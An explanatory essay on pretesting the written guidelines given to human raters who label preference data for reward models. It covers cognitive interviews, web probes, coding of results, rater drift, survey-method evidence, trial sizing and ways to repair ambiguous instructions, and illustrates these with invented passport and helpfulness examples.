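Raters can draw the wrong lesson from an example. After reading Anthropic's example about the price of a flight, one rater might conclude that rough estimates are welcome, and another that a good answer recommends a search engine. The interviewer can ask, "Based on this example, what would you do with other requests?"

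The most informative material is a set of pairs on which competing readings lead to different choices. A developer who has listed the gaps in a guideline can turn each one into a pair:

1. Write down two readings of the gap, each as an instruction that a conscientious rater could follow.
2. Write two responses so that one reading favours the first and the other favours the second.
3. Remove other differences, such as length or politeness, as far as possible.
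4. Ask a colleague to apply each written reading to the pair, and rewrite the pair if the choices don't come out as planned.
5. Record the predicted choices before the first interview.

The pairs below follow this method.

| What the guideline leaves open | Request | One reading favours | Another reading favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "helpful" means | "How long should I boil an egg?" | Quick to use: "Eight minutes." | Informative: "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." |
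| Which criterion comes first | "Which planets have rings?" | Accuracy: "Saturn and Uranus." | Completeness: "Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune and Mars." |
| Who the user is | "Correct this: 'Him and me was late.'" | Someone in a hurry: "He and I were late." | A learner: the same correction with the grammar explained |
| Whose taste counts | "Suggest a film for tonight." | Most people's: a popular comedy | The rater's own: a slow, much-praised drama, if the rater likes those |
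| Whether a question can win | "How long does it take to get a passport?" | Answer what was asked: "Six weeks." | Get the right figure: "Which country, and is it a renewal?" |

The planets pair works only if raters know that Mars has no rings and that the short answer leaves out two planets, so the interviewer should supply those facts. The film pair works only if the interviewer later asks about the rater's own taste. In the original passport pair, "Six weeks." is both shorter and more direct than the hedged answer. A fairer test of hedging would compare two ten-word answers, such as "Six weeks from the day the office receives your form" and "Usually four to six weeks, but longer in the summer".

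If the guideline doesn't say how to handle ties, the developer can show the rater two equally wrong answers, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" for the capital of Australia, and watch whether the rater hesitates, skips the pair or looks for a small difference. The set should also include a pair for which every reading of the guideline favors the same answer, because a rater who gets that one wrong may not be paying attention.

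### A protocol for the passport question

Suppose the guideline is still the single line "Choose the more helpful response", and its authors want raters to favour whatever will get the user to the right figure. An interview could run as follows:

1. **Opening.** The interviewer says, "We are testing the instruction, not you. Nothing you say will affect your pay or your quality score."
2. **Practice.** The rater counts the windows at home aloud, then thinks aloud while judging one unrelated pair.
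3. **Choices.** The rater silently compares "Six weeks." (A) with the hedged answer (B). Then come two variants with the clarifying question (C): B against C, and A against C.
4. **Meaning.** "What does 'helpful' mean to you here?"
5. **Paraphrase.** "How would you explain this instruction to a new colleague?"
6. **User.** "Who did you imagine was asking?"
7. **Response C.** The interviewer shows A and C again. "Tell me about your choice here. Was it easy or difficult?"
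8. **Standard and taste.** "Which of these would the people who wrote the instruction want you to choose? Which would you rather receive yourself?"

None of the probes suggests that asking the user a question might be good or bad. Two of the questions come last because raters could infer from them that the company's standard may differ from their own taste.

The three choices are a check on what raters say. In the order of step 3, a rater who reads the guideline as answering the question as asked would choose A, B and A; one who reads it as leaving the user knowing the most would choose B, B and A; and one who reads it as intended would choose B, C and C. The answers below are invented.

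| Rater | Choices | Invented answer | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, A | "It answers the question. They asked how long, and C doesn't tell them." | Reads "helpful" as answering the question as asked |
| 2 | B, C, C | "It gets them the right number. You can't do that without knowing the country." | Intended reading |
| 3 | B, B, A | "C would get them the right number in the end. But people hate being asked things back." | Intended reading, but counts the user's annoyance heavily |

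Rater 3 understands what the authors want but disagrees about how much a user's patience matters. Rater 3's choices match those of someone who wants the user to know as much as possible, so anyone who coded only the choices would record the wrong reading of the guideline. Defining "helpful" would change Rater 1's labels but might not change Rater 3's.

The developer could revise the line to read:

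"Choose the response more likely to lead this user to the right answer. If the answer depends on something the user has not said, a response that asks for it can be the better choice. Do not mark it down just because the user has to reply."

The first two sentences correct Rater 1's reading, and the third settles Rater 3's objection by applying company policy. A developer who wanted to learn how people feel about clarifying questions should leave out the third sentence and keep Rater 3's labels as they are.

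The second round needs new raters because the first group has already spent an hour thinking about the word "helpful". It should repeat the three comparisons and add a pair to identify raters who apply the new rule too broadly. In this pair, the user could ask, "What is 15% of £80?", and the responses could be "£12" and "Is that for a tip?"

Suppose that nine of ten new raters choose C over A, but three also choose "Is that for a tip?" One of the three explains that the user hadn't said what the calculation was for. The revision has corrected the first misreading but introduced a new one. The developer might add, "Reward a question only if the user's reply could change the answer", and test that sentence in a short third round.

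The explanations matter more than the counts because raters often change their choices even under the same instructions, as those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. A few different choices in a group of ten may be chance variation.

### Written probes for larger samples

Ten interviews can show that some raters interpret a guideline in a particular way, but not how common that interpretation is. To measure that, survey researchers use web probing, which puts the probes in an online survey as written questions. If 20% of 300 usable answers showed the interpretation, a developer could estimate its frequency among all raters to within about 5 percentage points.

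Behr, Meitinger and colleagues (2017), in *Web probing*, describe three types of probe, which are easy to adapt:

- Category selection: "You chose 'Six weeks.' Please explain why."
- Comprehension: "What do you consider a 'helpful' response?"
- Specific: "What kind of user were you thinking of?"

Each probe appeared on its own screen straight after the question. Up to eight or nine probes in a 15-minute survey seemed to work well. On average, 9% of answers were unusable, rising to 30% when people had little knowledge of the topic or interest in it. Written probes can expose misreadings that no one suspected. In one international survey, many Mexican respondents thought "social security benefits" referred to safety from crime.

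The order of the probes affects the answers. Behr, Bandilla and colleagues found in *Cognitive probes in web surveys* that people who had already explained many of their choices were more likely to keep giving reasons when a later probe asked for something else. A developer should therefore ask raters what "helpful" means before asking them to justify a series of choices.

Hadler (2025), in *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, tested when to ask probes and whether to offer a list of answers. In an experiment, 2,184 people rated their satisfaction with life, then with their relationship and their health. Each question had a probe about what they had been thinking of, which they received either immediately or after several unrelated questions. They answered the probes by either typing or ticking items on a list.

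| Probe about satisfaction with life | Uninterpretable or missing answers | Usable answers that mentioned relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, immediately | 20% | 16% |
| Typed, later | 25% | 26% |
| List, immediately | 2% | 49% |
| List, later | 4% | 48% |

People who typed their answers later in the survey mentioned relationships more often, apparently because the survey had asked about relationships in the meantime. Hadler therefore recommends using late probes sparingly. Having people choose from a list produced far fewer useless answers, but it tripled mentions of relationships when people were asked immediately. We can't tell from the experiment whether the list reminded them of real thoughts or suggested new ones. A list that includes "asks for missing information" could similarly suggest that reading to a rater. It is safer to collect typed answers first, and later count readings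 with a list built from what raters said in the interviews.

Immediate probes have a drawback too, since other studies found they can affect answers to later questions on the same subject. The developer can limit this by probing each rater on only one or two pairs and varying the pairs across raters.

Written probes also don't allow follow-up questions when an answer is vague. But Behr and Neuert (2023) report that web probing and face-to-face interviews detect very similar problems and lead to the same suggestions for revision. A developer with raters in many countries and no trained interviewers could reasonably start with written probes.

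### Coding and reporting the results

After each interview, the interviewer writes a summary of what the rater chose, how the rater understood the wording and where any difficulty arose. Two people should code the summaries independently and compare their codes, because deciding what a rater meant requires interpretation. A useful first code is the step where the problem arose: comprehension, retrieval, judgement or mapping.

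| Step | Invented remark | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | "Helpful means short." | Define the word |
| Retrieval | "I didn't know waiting times went up in summer." | Supply the facts, or choose raters who know them |
| Judgement | "C is right, but it would annoy me." | Decide whose view counts |
| Mapping | "They were equal, but I had to click on one." | Add a tie, or explain what to do |

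Only the first remark shows a misreading, and a longer definition would do little to fix the problems behind the other three. The coders should also compare groups of raters. If most of the people who think "helpful" means "short" learned English as a second language, or came from the same earlier project, the developer can check whether that background explains the reading. The counts describe only the people interviewed and can't be used to estimate percentages for the whole pool.

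The hardest distinction is between a misreading and a real difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that adapting a model to different users may make sense when their values differ, but that the developer should improve the question when raters understood a criterion differently. The last two probes in the protocol help separate the two cases. Rater 3 would probably say that the guideline's authors want C but that A would be nicer to receive, while Rater 1 would expect them to want A. Raters may also invent a respectable reason after the fact, so the coders should trust an explanation more when it fits all three choices.

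The report should describe the participants, the interviewers, the probes and the method of analysis, and include the full protocol as an appendix. For each part of the guideline, it should record the old wording, how participants interpreted it, the new wording and what happened when new raters used it. It should mark which changes corrected a misreading and which imposed a policy, and name whoever made the policy decision. An entry for the passport guideline would include the needless question about the tip, so that nobody later removes the sentence that prevents it.

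### Raters learn what gets approved

Raters answer the same question far more often than survey respondents do. According to Zhang and colleagues, each rater judged an average of about 225 examples for MultiPref and 75 for HelpSteer2. Someone who judged ten pairs an hour full time would pass 1,000 within three weeks. Lambert lists the effect of this repetition on raters' preferences as an open question.

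Raters' habits change as they work. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), which describes a labelling tool, reports that people consulted the written rules especially at the beginning of a task and often looked back at their own earlier labels. A rater's early guess about clarifying questions could therefore replace the guideline. A pretest with newcomers can't detect this drift, so the developer should interview some raters again after a few hundred pairs and ask them to explain the instruction before they look at it.

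Raters also have a financial reason to find out what the checkers want. For *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, only raters who agreed closely enough with experts' labels could start work. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, raters first completed 30 practice items and discussed their incorrect or ambiguous judgements with the researchers. The researchers then inspected 20% of each finished batch, and gave the whole batch to someone else if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong. These are reasonable ways to control quality, but they teach raters which answers pass. A rater may learn to reject every clarifying question without believing that the word "helpful" excludes such questions.

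Raters may also learn which reasons they are expected to give. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort raters' written reasons for their choices. Factors close to the project's own criteria appeared in 90.1% of these reasons and matters of style in only 5.9%, which the paper took as a sign that its guidance to focus on substance had worked. That may be right, but raters who know they shouldn't judge on style could also be swayed by it and leave it out of their explanations.

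For the same reason, the interviewer should not be the person who scores the rater's work, and should include pairs that have no approved answer. Interviewing people who have read the guideline but have had no feedback also helps. If trained raters choose C and these newcomers choose A, the trained raters probably learned the rule about clarifying questions from corrections rather than from the text.

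Meetings between raters can hide gaps in the guideline in the same way. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two people labelled psychological defences in supportive conversations over four practice rounds. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and the team updated the written rules. Their agreement, measured by kappa, started at 0.496 and rose by 34.5%. The improvement could have come from the better rules or from what the two had told each other. To find out, the team could have given the final rules to two people who had not attended the meetings.

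## What is known about whether pretesting works

Cognitive interviews are good at finding words that people interpret differently, but it is much less certain that the revised questions work better. Most of the evidence comes from surveys. The experiments on labelling and preference data show that instructions can change labels, but they don't show that pretesting the instructions improves the labels.

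### A correct diagnosis and a disappointing repair

Lenzner, Hadler and Neuert (2022), in *An experimental test of the effectiveness of cognitive interviewing in pretesting questionnaires*, tested one question in interviews and then in a large survey. The question asked people to rate their "overall financial knowledge" from 1 to 7. In ten interviews, some participants took this to mean knowledge of complex matters such as the stock market, and they rated themselves lower than those who took it to mean managing their own money. The question's designers had meant both, so the researchers added a definition that included both.

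Researchers then randomly gave 2,200 people in an online survey either the original question or the revised one, and asked them what they had considered when answering.

| What people said they had considered | Original question | Revised question |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly complex financial topics | 26.2% | 22.0% |
| Mainly their own finances | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| Both, as intended | 33.9% | 32.7% |

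The interviews had found a real problem. Under the original wording, people who thought mainly of complex topics rated themselves 3.74 on average, against 4.52 for those who thought of their own finances. But the definition mostly replaced one partial reading with the other, without raising the share of people with the intended reading. This may be because most of it was about personal finances, or because people skipped it.

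Lenzner and colleagues also tested whether answers to the revised question were more closely related to things that should accompany financial knowledge, such as careful money habits and life satisfaction. The relationships were slightly stronger, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each extra point of rated knowledge was associated with 0.39 more points of life satisfaction under the original question and 0.48 under the revised one. The difference has a standard error of 0.07, so the revision could plausibly have weakened the relationship slightly or strengthened it by more than half. Life satisfaction is also an indirect test of whether people understood a question about money.

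A definition of "helpful" could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it says that a response should be direct but should ask for missing information when the answer depends on it, then gives five examples of directness and one of a good question. Raters might then favour short answers more than they did before.

Lenzner and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with broadly similar results. Willis and Schechter (1997) used interviews to predict how rewording five questions would change the answers, and four of the five predictions held in surveys. Forsyth and colleagues (2004) revised 12 questions after expert reviews, a formal checklist and interviews. In the telephone survey that followed, interviewers reported that respondents had fewer difficulties with the revised questions, but the interviewers themselves had more trouble with them, for example in reading them out. Because all 12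 questions went through several kinds of review, the experiment can't show what the interviews contributed.

### Do problems found in interviews predict errors?

Fixing a problem in a question improves the data only if the problem affects the answers. In *Evaluating Survey Questions* (2012), Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau compared results from cognitive interviews with several other measures of question quality. They used 15 questions in five sets of three, and each set asked about the same thing in different ways. Four experts rated every question, and five interviewers tested them in 45 interviews. The statistical measures came from online surveys of 2,410 and 3,000 people.

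The researchers estimated one statistic, validity, by correlating answers to each question with answers to another that should be related to it. A second statistic came from latent class analysis, which infers error rates by comparing people's answers to several questions on the same topic, without knowing the true answers. The methods could disagree widely, as they did on the set of questions about diet.

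| Question about diet | Interviews that found a problem | Strength of correlation with support for a healthy diet | Combined error rate from latent class analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you, from 0 to 9? | 60% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Do you care strongly, somewhat, a little or not at all? | 0% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Do you worry about what you eat, or not? | 13% | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The interviews and the correlations both make the 0-to-9 question the worst of the three. Latent class analysis makes it the best.

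Across all 15 questions, validity was also lower the more often interviews found a problem (a correlation of −0.56). But questions with more interview problems also tended to have lower error rates in the latent class analysis (−0.57), the opposite of what one would expect. With only 15 questions, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to −0.83, and the uncertainty is even greater because the questions came in related sets.

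The conflict is not a good reason to distrust the interviews. Latent class analysis assumes that, among people with the same true answer, errors on different questions are unrelated. This assumption fails when people misunderstand a term in the same way each time. Yan and colleagues conclude that the analysis is no substitute for measuring validity directly.

They also found that interviewers agreed only weakly on which questions had problems. Among three interviewers who had each done at least seven interviews, the correlations in how often they found a problem with each question ranged from 0.14 to 0.33. Experts and interviewers largely agreed on which questions had answers that were hard to remember (a correlation of 0.86), but not at all on which questions were hard to understand (−0.09). Ambiguity is a problem of understanding, so a developer can't assume that two methods of looking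 for it will find it in the same places.

The researchers had also made two questions worse on purpose. One asked whether local people help "other people", which is vaguer than asking whether they help their neighbours. Only interviews picked out this question, and no method picked out the other.

In another comparison, expert review did better than cognitive interviews. *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions* (Maitland, 2015) used questions whose answers researchers had checked against records. Expert review alone explained 36% of the variation in accuracy between questions, and cognitive interviews alone explained 7%. Together they explained 41%, so interviews added only 5 percentage points to expert review.

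Maitland also looked at whether people gave the same answer two weeks later. Interview findings about memory helped predict unstable answers, but findings about meaning did not, which would be expected if people misread words the same way each time. Problems of meaning did help predict how often people asked for clarification.

These questions with checkable answers may be a poor guide to judgements of helpfulness. Maitland and Presser found, in *How Do Question Evaluation Methods Compare in Predicting Problems Observed in Typical Survey Conditions?* (2018), that the methods performed somewhat differently for subjective questions than for objective ones. They also found partial support for the idea that several methods predict problems better than one. A developer who can do both expert review and interviews should have experts criticise the draft first, then interview raters about the improved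 version.

### Interviewers can suggest a misreading

Interviewers can also create the problems they report. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*. For each of 45 questions in a draft health survey, they devised an interpretation that few people would reach on their own. They randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of interview and analysed 67 of the recordings.

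In 41 of these, the interviewer used directive probes, asking outright about the unlikely interpretation. For instance, after a question about whether people should be judged by their own actions, the interviewer asked, "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" In the other 26, the interviewer asked an open question: "who were you picturing doing the judging?"

| Participant's answer to the probe | Directive probe | Open probe |
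|---|---|---|
| Only the unlikely interpretation | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| The unlikely interpretation and another | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| A different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| "No", with no alternative | 41.6% | – |

Directive probes roughly doubled the share of answers that included the unlikely interpretation, from 22.8% with open probes to 45.2%. The effect was concentrated among participants without a bachelor's degree, for whom the share was 21% with open probes and 53% with directive ones. For participants with a degree, it was 26% and 31%.

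Some of the extra agreement may be genuine, since recognising a thought is easier than putting it into words. Conrad and colleagues doubt this explains much, because the probes came straight after the answers. The unlikely interpretations were also less rare than the researchers intended, as the 22.8% shows. When someone struggled with an open probe, interviewers could read out a list of possible interpretations that included the unlikely one.

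In a guideline pretest, a directive probe such as "Did you take 'helpful' to mean short?" could make a misreading look more common than it is. If raters behaved like these participants, four or five out of ten would say yes, but only about two would have said it unprompted. The developer might then add a warning against short answers and push all raters towards long ones. Directive probes also hide other misreadings, because few people who answer yes or no go on to say what they had in mind.

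The question "What did 'helpful' mean to you here?" avoids both problems. An interviewer can still check an interpretation the rater has already hinted at. For example, if a rater says, "C doesn't tell them anything," the interviewer can ask, "Do you mean that a helpful response has to contain an answer?"

### Experiments on labelling instructions

The labelling experiments described earlier compare guidelines rather than ways of developing them. Raters agreed far more often under the detailed criteria that Röttger and colleagues tested, but the experiment doesn't show that interviews would have led anyone to write those criteria.

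The project on psychological defences looks more like a pretest, but it had no comparison pair of raters who practised for just as long under the original rules.

Researchers could test pretesting inexpensively on labelling tasks with checkable answers. For example, raters could decide whether receipts show a furniture purchase, using either a first draft of the instructions or a pretested version, and the researchers could score every label against the official definition. If the pretested version produced more accurate labels, that would show that pretesting can improve instructions for labelling, though not necessarily instructions about helpfulness.

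### Steering preference labels

The experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to preference data. The researchers trained people to judge paths in a computer game either by the points collected or by the quality of the decisions, and the training moved people's choices towards the standard they were taught.

Another experiment shifted people's choices without training them. With about 40 people in each group, one group saw the points each path had earned, a second saw how far each path fell short of the best possible play, and a third saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but the first two groups' choices still moved towards the measure they saw.

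Changing only the question had weaker and less predictable effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards counting points, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, but the only significant effect was to make people judge the quality of the decisions instead. These tests compared individual choices from only nine or ten people per group, so they probably overstate how certain the effects are.

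The results show that developers can steer labels, but not that steering makes the labels more valid. The same techniques moved people towards opposing readings, so whether a change is an improvement depends on which reading the developer wants. If a company wants answers that users can safely act on, but its trainers teach raters to prefer answers that give a single usable figure, successful training will make the labels more reliable and less valid.

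Steering improves validity when the target is what the guideline's writers want judged. In the game, the researchers could define each target exactly because they had set the points. A developer who wants raters to judge helpfulness needs independent evidence of what the labels should be.

Labels that follow the target closely may still be poor training data, a problem that testing only the labels would miss. People trained to count points followed that rule much more closely than untrained people, but reward models fitted to their choices under the same rule did worse. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering the game's rewards from comparisons of point totals.

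### A trial of a pretested guideline

None of the experiments above randomly assigned raters to an original or a pretested preference guideline, then trained a reward model on each set of labels. A trial that did so could run as follows:

1. Several of the guideline's authors independently label a large set of pairs. The researchers keep the pairs on which the authors agree and lock the labels away.
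2. A separate team pretests the guideline in at least two rounds of interviews and revises it, using other pairs.
3. An expert who has seen neither the interviews nor the locked labels writes a third version of about the same length as the pretested one.
4. The researchers randomly assign new raters to one of the three guidelines. All groups judge the same pairs and receive no feedback.
5. After the last pair, each rater explains in writing what "helpful" meant.
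6. The researchers train a reward model on each group's labels and test it on new pairs.

The test includes the expert's version because Maitland found that expert review predicted accuracy better than interviews did. If the pretested guideline beats the original but not the expert's version, the interviews may have added little. Including it also helps control for the possibility that any longer guideline makes raters more careful.

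The main outcome should be how often raters choose the response that the authors chose. The researchers should report it separately for pairs where a hedged answer should win, pairs where a clarifying question should win, and pairs where a direct answer should win. If a guideline taught raters to reward every question, they would agree with the authors very often on the second kind of pair and very rarely on the third.

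The written explanations help show why a guideline succeeded or failed. If more raters report the intended reading but their labels don't change, the misreading may not have affected the labels on these pairs. If labels improve but the reported readings don't change, the raters may have been paying more attention.

### How many raters the trial needs

In the earlier passport example, 49% of labels favoured the hedged answer when 40% of raters misread the guideline. Suppose pretesting raises this to 60%, which under the same assumptions means cutting the share of misreaders to about 21%. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p1 to p2 at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements in each group is

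n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

With p1 at 0.49 and p2 at 0.60, the bracket is 0.49 and the divisor is 0.0121, so n is about 320.

But choices by the same rater are not independent. If each rater judges m pairs and the correlation between one rater's choices is ρ, the researchers must multiply n by the design effect from earlier, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so they need about 920 judgements.

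Assuming a correlation of 0.1 could be too optimistic. If 40% of raters hold the second reading and apply it to every pair of the same kind, the correlation is 0.36, the same as for teams who shared a reading. The table shows how much this difference in correlation matters.

| Correlation between one rater's choices | Pairs per rater | Judgements per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 320 | 320 |
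| 0.1 | 5 | 445 | 89 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 920 | 46 |
| 0.36 | 5 | 780 | 155 |
| 0.36 | 20 | 2,490 | 125 |

The researchers should therefore estimate the correlation in a small pilot before setting the size of the trial. If it is high, recruiting more raters helps far more than giving each rater more pairs. They should also draw each rater's pairs from a pool of several hundred, because a result based on the same 20 pairs might not hold for other pairs.

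Detecting smaller improvements requires much larger trials. A rise from 49% to 54% takes about 1,560 independent judgements in each group to detect, or about 4,500 if each rater judges 20 pairs and judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. An effect that small is quite possible, since the definition in the survey on financial knowledge changed the share of people with any particular interpretation by less than six percentage points.

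### From better labels to a better reward model

A group of 920 judgements is enough to compare labels, but probably not to train a useful reward model. HelpSteer3, for comparison, contains more than 40,000 labelled pairs. It makes sense to compare the labels first and collect enough for training only if the pretested guideline brings raters' labels closer to the authors' labels.

The reward models should start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs, with the same number of labels and the same settings. Each group needs more than one model, because a difference between two models could come from which raters happened to be in each group. The researchers can estimate how much the choice of raters affects the result by repeatedly sampling raters from each group with replacement and retraining on their labels.

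Each model then scores new responses that differ in one respect at a time:

- A correct answer with a hedge should score higher than a wrong answer without one.
- For an incomplete request, a question about the missing detail should score higher than a guess.
- For a complete request, a direct answer should score higher than a needless question.

Better labels may not lead to better scores from the reward model. Evidence from Zhou and colleagues suggests that reward models can penalise hedging far more than the raters did. If the pretested guideline improved the labels but not the scores, the developer would have reason to change the training data, for example by adding pairs that differ only in the hedge, before paying for another round of interviews.

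A single trial tests one revision of one guideline. Interviewers agree poorly about which questions have problems, so another team interviewing raters about the same draft could revise it differently. To learn whether pretesting works in general, researchers would have to repeat the trial with several guidelines and have a different team pretest each one. Eight guidelines, each with 920 judgements of the original and 920 of the pretested version, would need 14,720 labels. At the $0.50 per label that Ghafouri and colleagues assume, the labels would cost $7,360, not counting the interviews or the reward models. If pretesting made no difference, the pretested version would have only about a 3.5% chance of winning at least seven of the eight trials.

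## Ways to repair a guideline, and what each costs

A developer who finds a gap in a guideline can close it with a rule, show raters how to handle it, or leave it open and record what they do. Most projects will need more than one of these repairs:

| Repair | Fits when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Define terms and rank criteria | The authors agree on what they want | Raters may skip the text, and the authors' values replace theirs |
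| Add examples | A distinction is hard to put into words | Raters may copy accidental features of the examples |
| Split "better" into separate ratings | Different products need a different balance | More ratings to collect, and someone must choose the weights |
| Allow ties or several acceptable answers | Both responses are often acceptable | Some raters will use the extra buttons to avoid a decision |
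| Answer raters' questions and circulate the rulings | The project lasts long enough for rulings to help | Staff time, and old labels to recheck |
| Keep the question open | The developer wants to learn what people prefer | Several labels per pair, and no single answer |

### Definitions and priorities

The simplest repair is to replace the vague word in the question with its definition, so that raters can't skip the definition. For example, raters can be asked "Which response is more likely to get this user to the right answer?" instead of "Which response is more helpful?"

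Separate definitions are less dependable. Survey respondents seldom open them unless warned that a familiar word has a special meaning. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, only the detailed criteria improved agreement. But Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a labelling company's advice to its customers, warns that longer workflows are harder for raters to get started on, and suggests putting a short summary before the details. A developer can use a pilot study to count how many pairs each rule affects, then keep the few most important rules on the screen and put the rest behind a link.

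Defining a term also means making value judgments. If the guideline puts accuracy before brevity, or ranks a clarifying question above a quick answer, its writers have decided how much patience to ask of users for a correct answer. That suits a company that wants raters to apply its own standard, but not one that wants to learn how patient people are.

### Examples, and what raters copy from them

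Examples can convey a distinction that guideline writers find hard to state, such as the difference between a useful hedge and an empty one. But people may copy more from the examples than the writers meant to teach. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 data sets that crowd workers helped write after reading instructions with examples. On average, the most common wording pattern in a data set's examples appeared in 73% of those examples and about 60% of the collected items.

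| Data set | Subject | Pattern | Share of instruction examples | Share of collected test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | Clarifying questions | "Are you", "Would you" or "Do you" | 72% | 89% |
| MC-TACO, one part | How long events last | "How long" | 100% | 88% |
| Quoref | What a phrase refers to | "What is the name" and variants | 36% | 60% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | "How do" or "How can" | 67% | 43% |

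For two of the data sets, the researchers compared items collected with and without examples to check whether the patterns just suited the subject, as "How long" suits questions about duration. The patterns were much less common without examples, so the workers had been copying. The researchers also trained small models only on items with the pattern, and these models scored about a quarter lower on items without it.

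These workers wrote text, whereas raters choose between two finished responses, so the results apply to preference labels only by analogy. A rater who sees three examples in which the preferred response asks a clarifying question might conclude that asking one is always better.

If a company wants all its raters to apply one standard, it is better to show them the same examples, chosen in opposing pairs so that a response that asks a question wins in one and loses in the other. Parmar and colleagues recommend a large, varied pool of examples, with a different random sample for each worker. That would be a mistake for such a company, because raters who see different examples work under different guidelines.

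### Separate ratings for separate qualities

In NVIDIA's first two HelpSteer data sets, the predecessors of HelpSteer3, raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate scores let a rater record that "Six weeks" is short and possibly wrong without deciding whether its brevity makes up for the risk. Raters still had to interpret the vague word "helpfulness", though, because it was one of the five scores.

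Scoring each quality separately postpones the decision about which matters most. The table below shows invented scores for the three passport responses on two qualities, and its last three columns combine those scores with different weights.

| Response | Leads to the right figure | Usable at once | Right figure counts triple | Equal weights | Usable at once counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
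| A: "Six weeks." | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **12** |
| B: the hedged answer | 2 | 3 | 9 | **5** | 11 |
| C: the clarifying question | 4 | 0 | **12** | 4 | 4 |

Each response wins under one set of weights, although the raters' scores never change. A company with several products can therefore favour quick answers in a voice assistant and careful ones in a travel service without buying new labels. But someone has to choose the weights, and if the developer fits them to labels for "which response is better overall", the weights will reflect the ambiguity of "better".

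Scoring each quality also takes more work than making one choice per pair, and each quality needs its own definition. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA collected a single overall comparison instead.

### Ties and several acceptable answers

A rater may find both responses acceptable, each under a sensible reading of the guideline. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and analyse what a developer loses by making the rater choose one.

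Suppose that 60 of 100 raters choose "Six weeks" over the clarifying question. Two very different groups could produce this result:

| | Accept only "Six weeks" | Accept only the question | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Tolerant group | 20 | 0 | 80, of whom half choose each response |

Forty people in the divided group reject "Six weeks", while nobody in the tolerant group does. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can reveal which answers raters would accept, but only if the task specifies what to do when several seem right. For a yes-or-no question, the developer could add "Maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

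They then examined how this affects the choice of an AI rater, using 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. Developers usually pick the model that best matches people's forced choices. They found that this method could select a model that performed up to 30% worse than the one chosen using the full sets of acceptable answers. In a task on toxic comments, the model ranked seventh of eight by the usual method performed best.

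The researchers used existing forced choices to estimate which answers people would accept, instead of asking them. This required an assumption about what share of the raters who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. In one analysis of the toxic comments with five models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best choice if that share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was the best choice if it was 30% or more. The 30% figure depends on this assumption, but the proof that forced choices hide information does not.

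An extra option could save money. In simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing an AI rater as three per item on a task that left raters to guess.

For preference labels, it makes sense to add "Both acceptable" and "Not covered by the guideline" buttons. A developer can count a "both" label as half a vote for each response, which moves the fitted reward gap between them towards zero. The "not covered" labels should go to the people who write the guideline. Some raters will press these buttons to avoid hard decisions, so the developer should check how often each rater uses them.

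### Questions from raters, and rulings

Raters will meet unforeseen cases. Mercor recommends a "clarification tracker", a shared spreadsheet in which raters enter questions and project leaders record the answers. When companies settle such questions in a chat channel, as they are tempted to do, people who join later struggle to catch up.

Mercor also advises companies to number each version of the instructions and store the version number with every label. Otherwise, a developer may train on labels that follow an abandoned rule, or penalise raters for labels that were correct under the instructions at the time.

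micro1, another labelling company, is more cautious. Its *Project Instructions* advises customers to avoid changing instructions during a project, because they then have to check every finished task against the new text, but it encourages them to add clarifications. The distinction is hard to maintain, because a clarification is a new rule for any rater who had read the instructions differently. For example, telling raters that they can prefer a response that asks a clarifying question changes the rule for those who had assumed they couldn't.

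Good records make relabeling cheaper. Suppose this ruling comes after 10,000 labels, and 600 of the pairs contain a clarifying question. At $0.50 per label, relabeling those pairs costs $300. If the developer can't tell which pairs they are, the safe course is to relabel everything for $5,000.

Both companies offer practical advice and cite no experiments. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models ask for missing details in scientific computing tasks, provides a small example. An expert first scored five trial cases, and the team compared the results with scores it had agreed on beforehand. Where the two differed, the team changed the rubric's wording and kept its own scores. In the main set of 80 cases, the expert flagged five as ambiguous under the rubric, and diverged systematically from an AI rater only on ambiguous cases of this kind. Because the study used a single expert, it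 can't show whether other people would have flagged the same cases.

A channel for raters' questions can't replace comparing their labels with the guideline authors' own, because people who misread a familiar word, as the survey respondents did, don't know they have anything to ask.

### Keeping the question open

Some gaps in a guideline are worth keeping. For example, a developer who wants to know whether people mind being asked for details shouldn't tell raters how to treat clarifying questions. Röttger and colleagues would call such a project descriptive.

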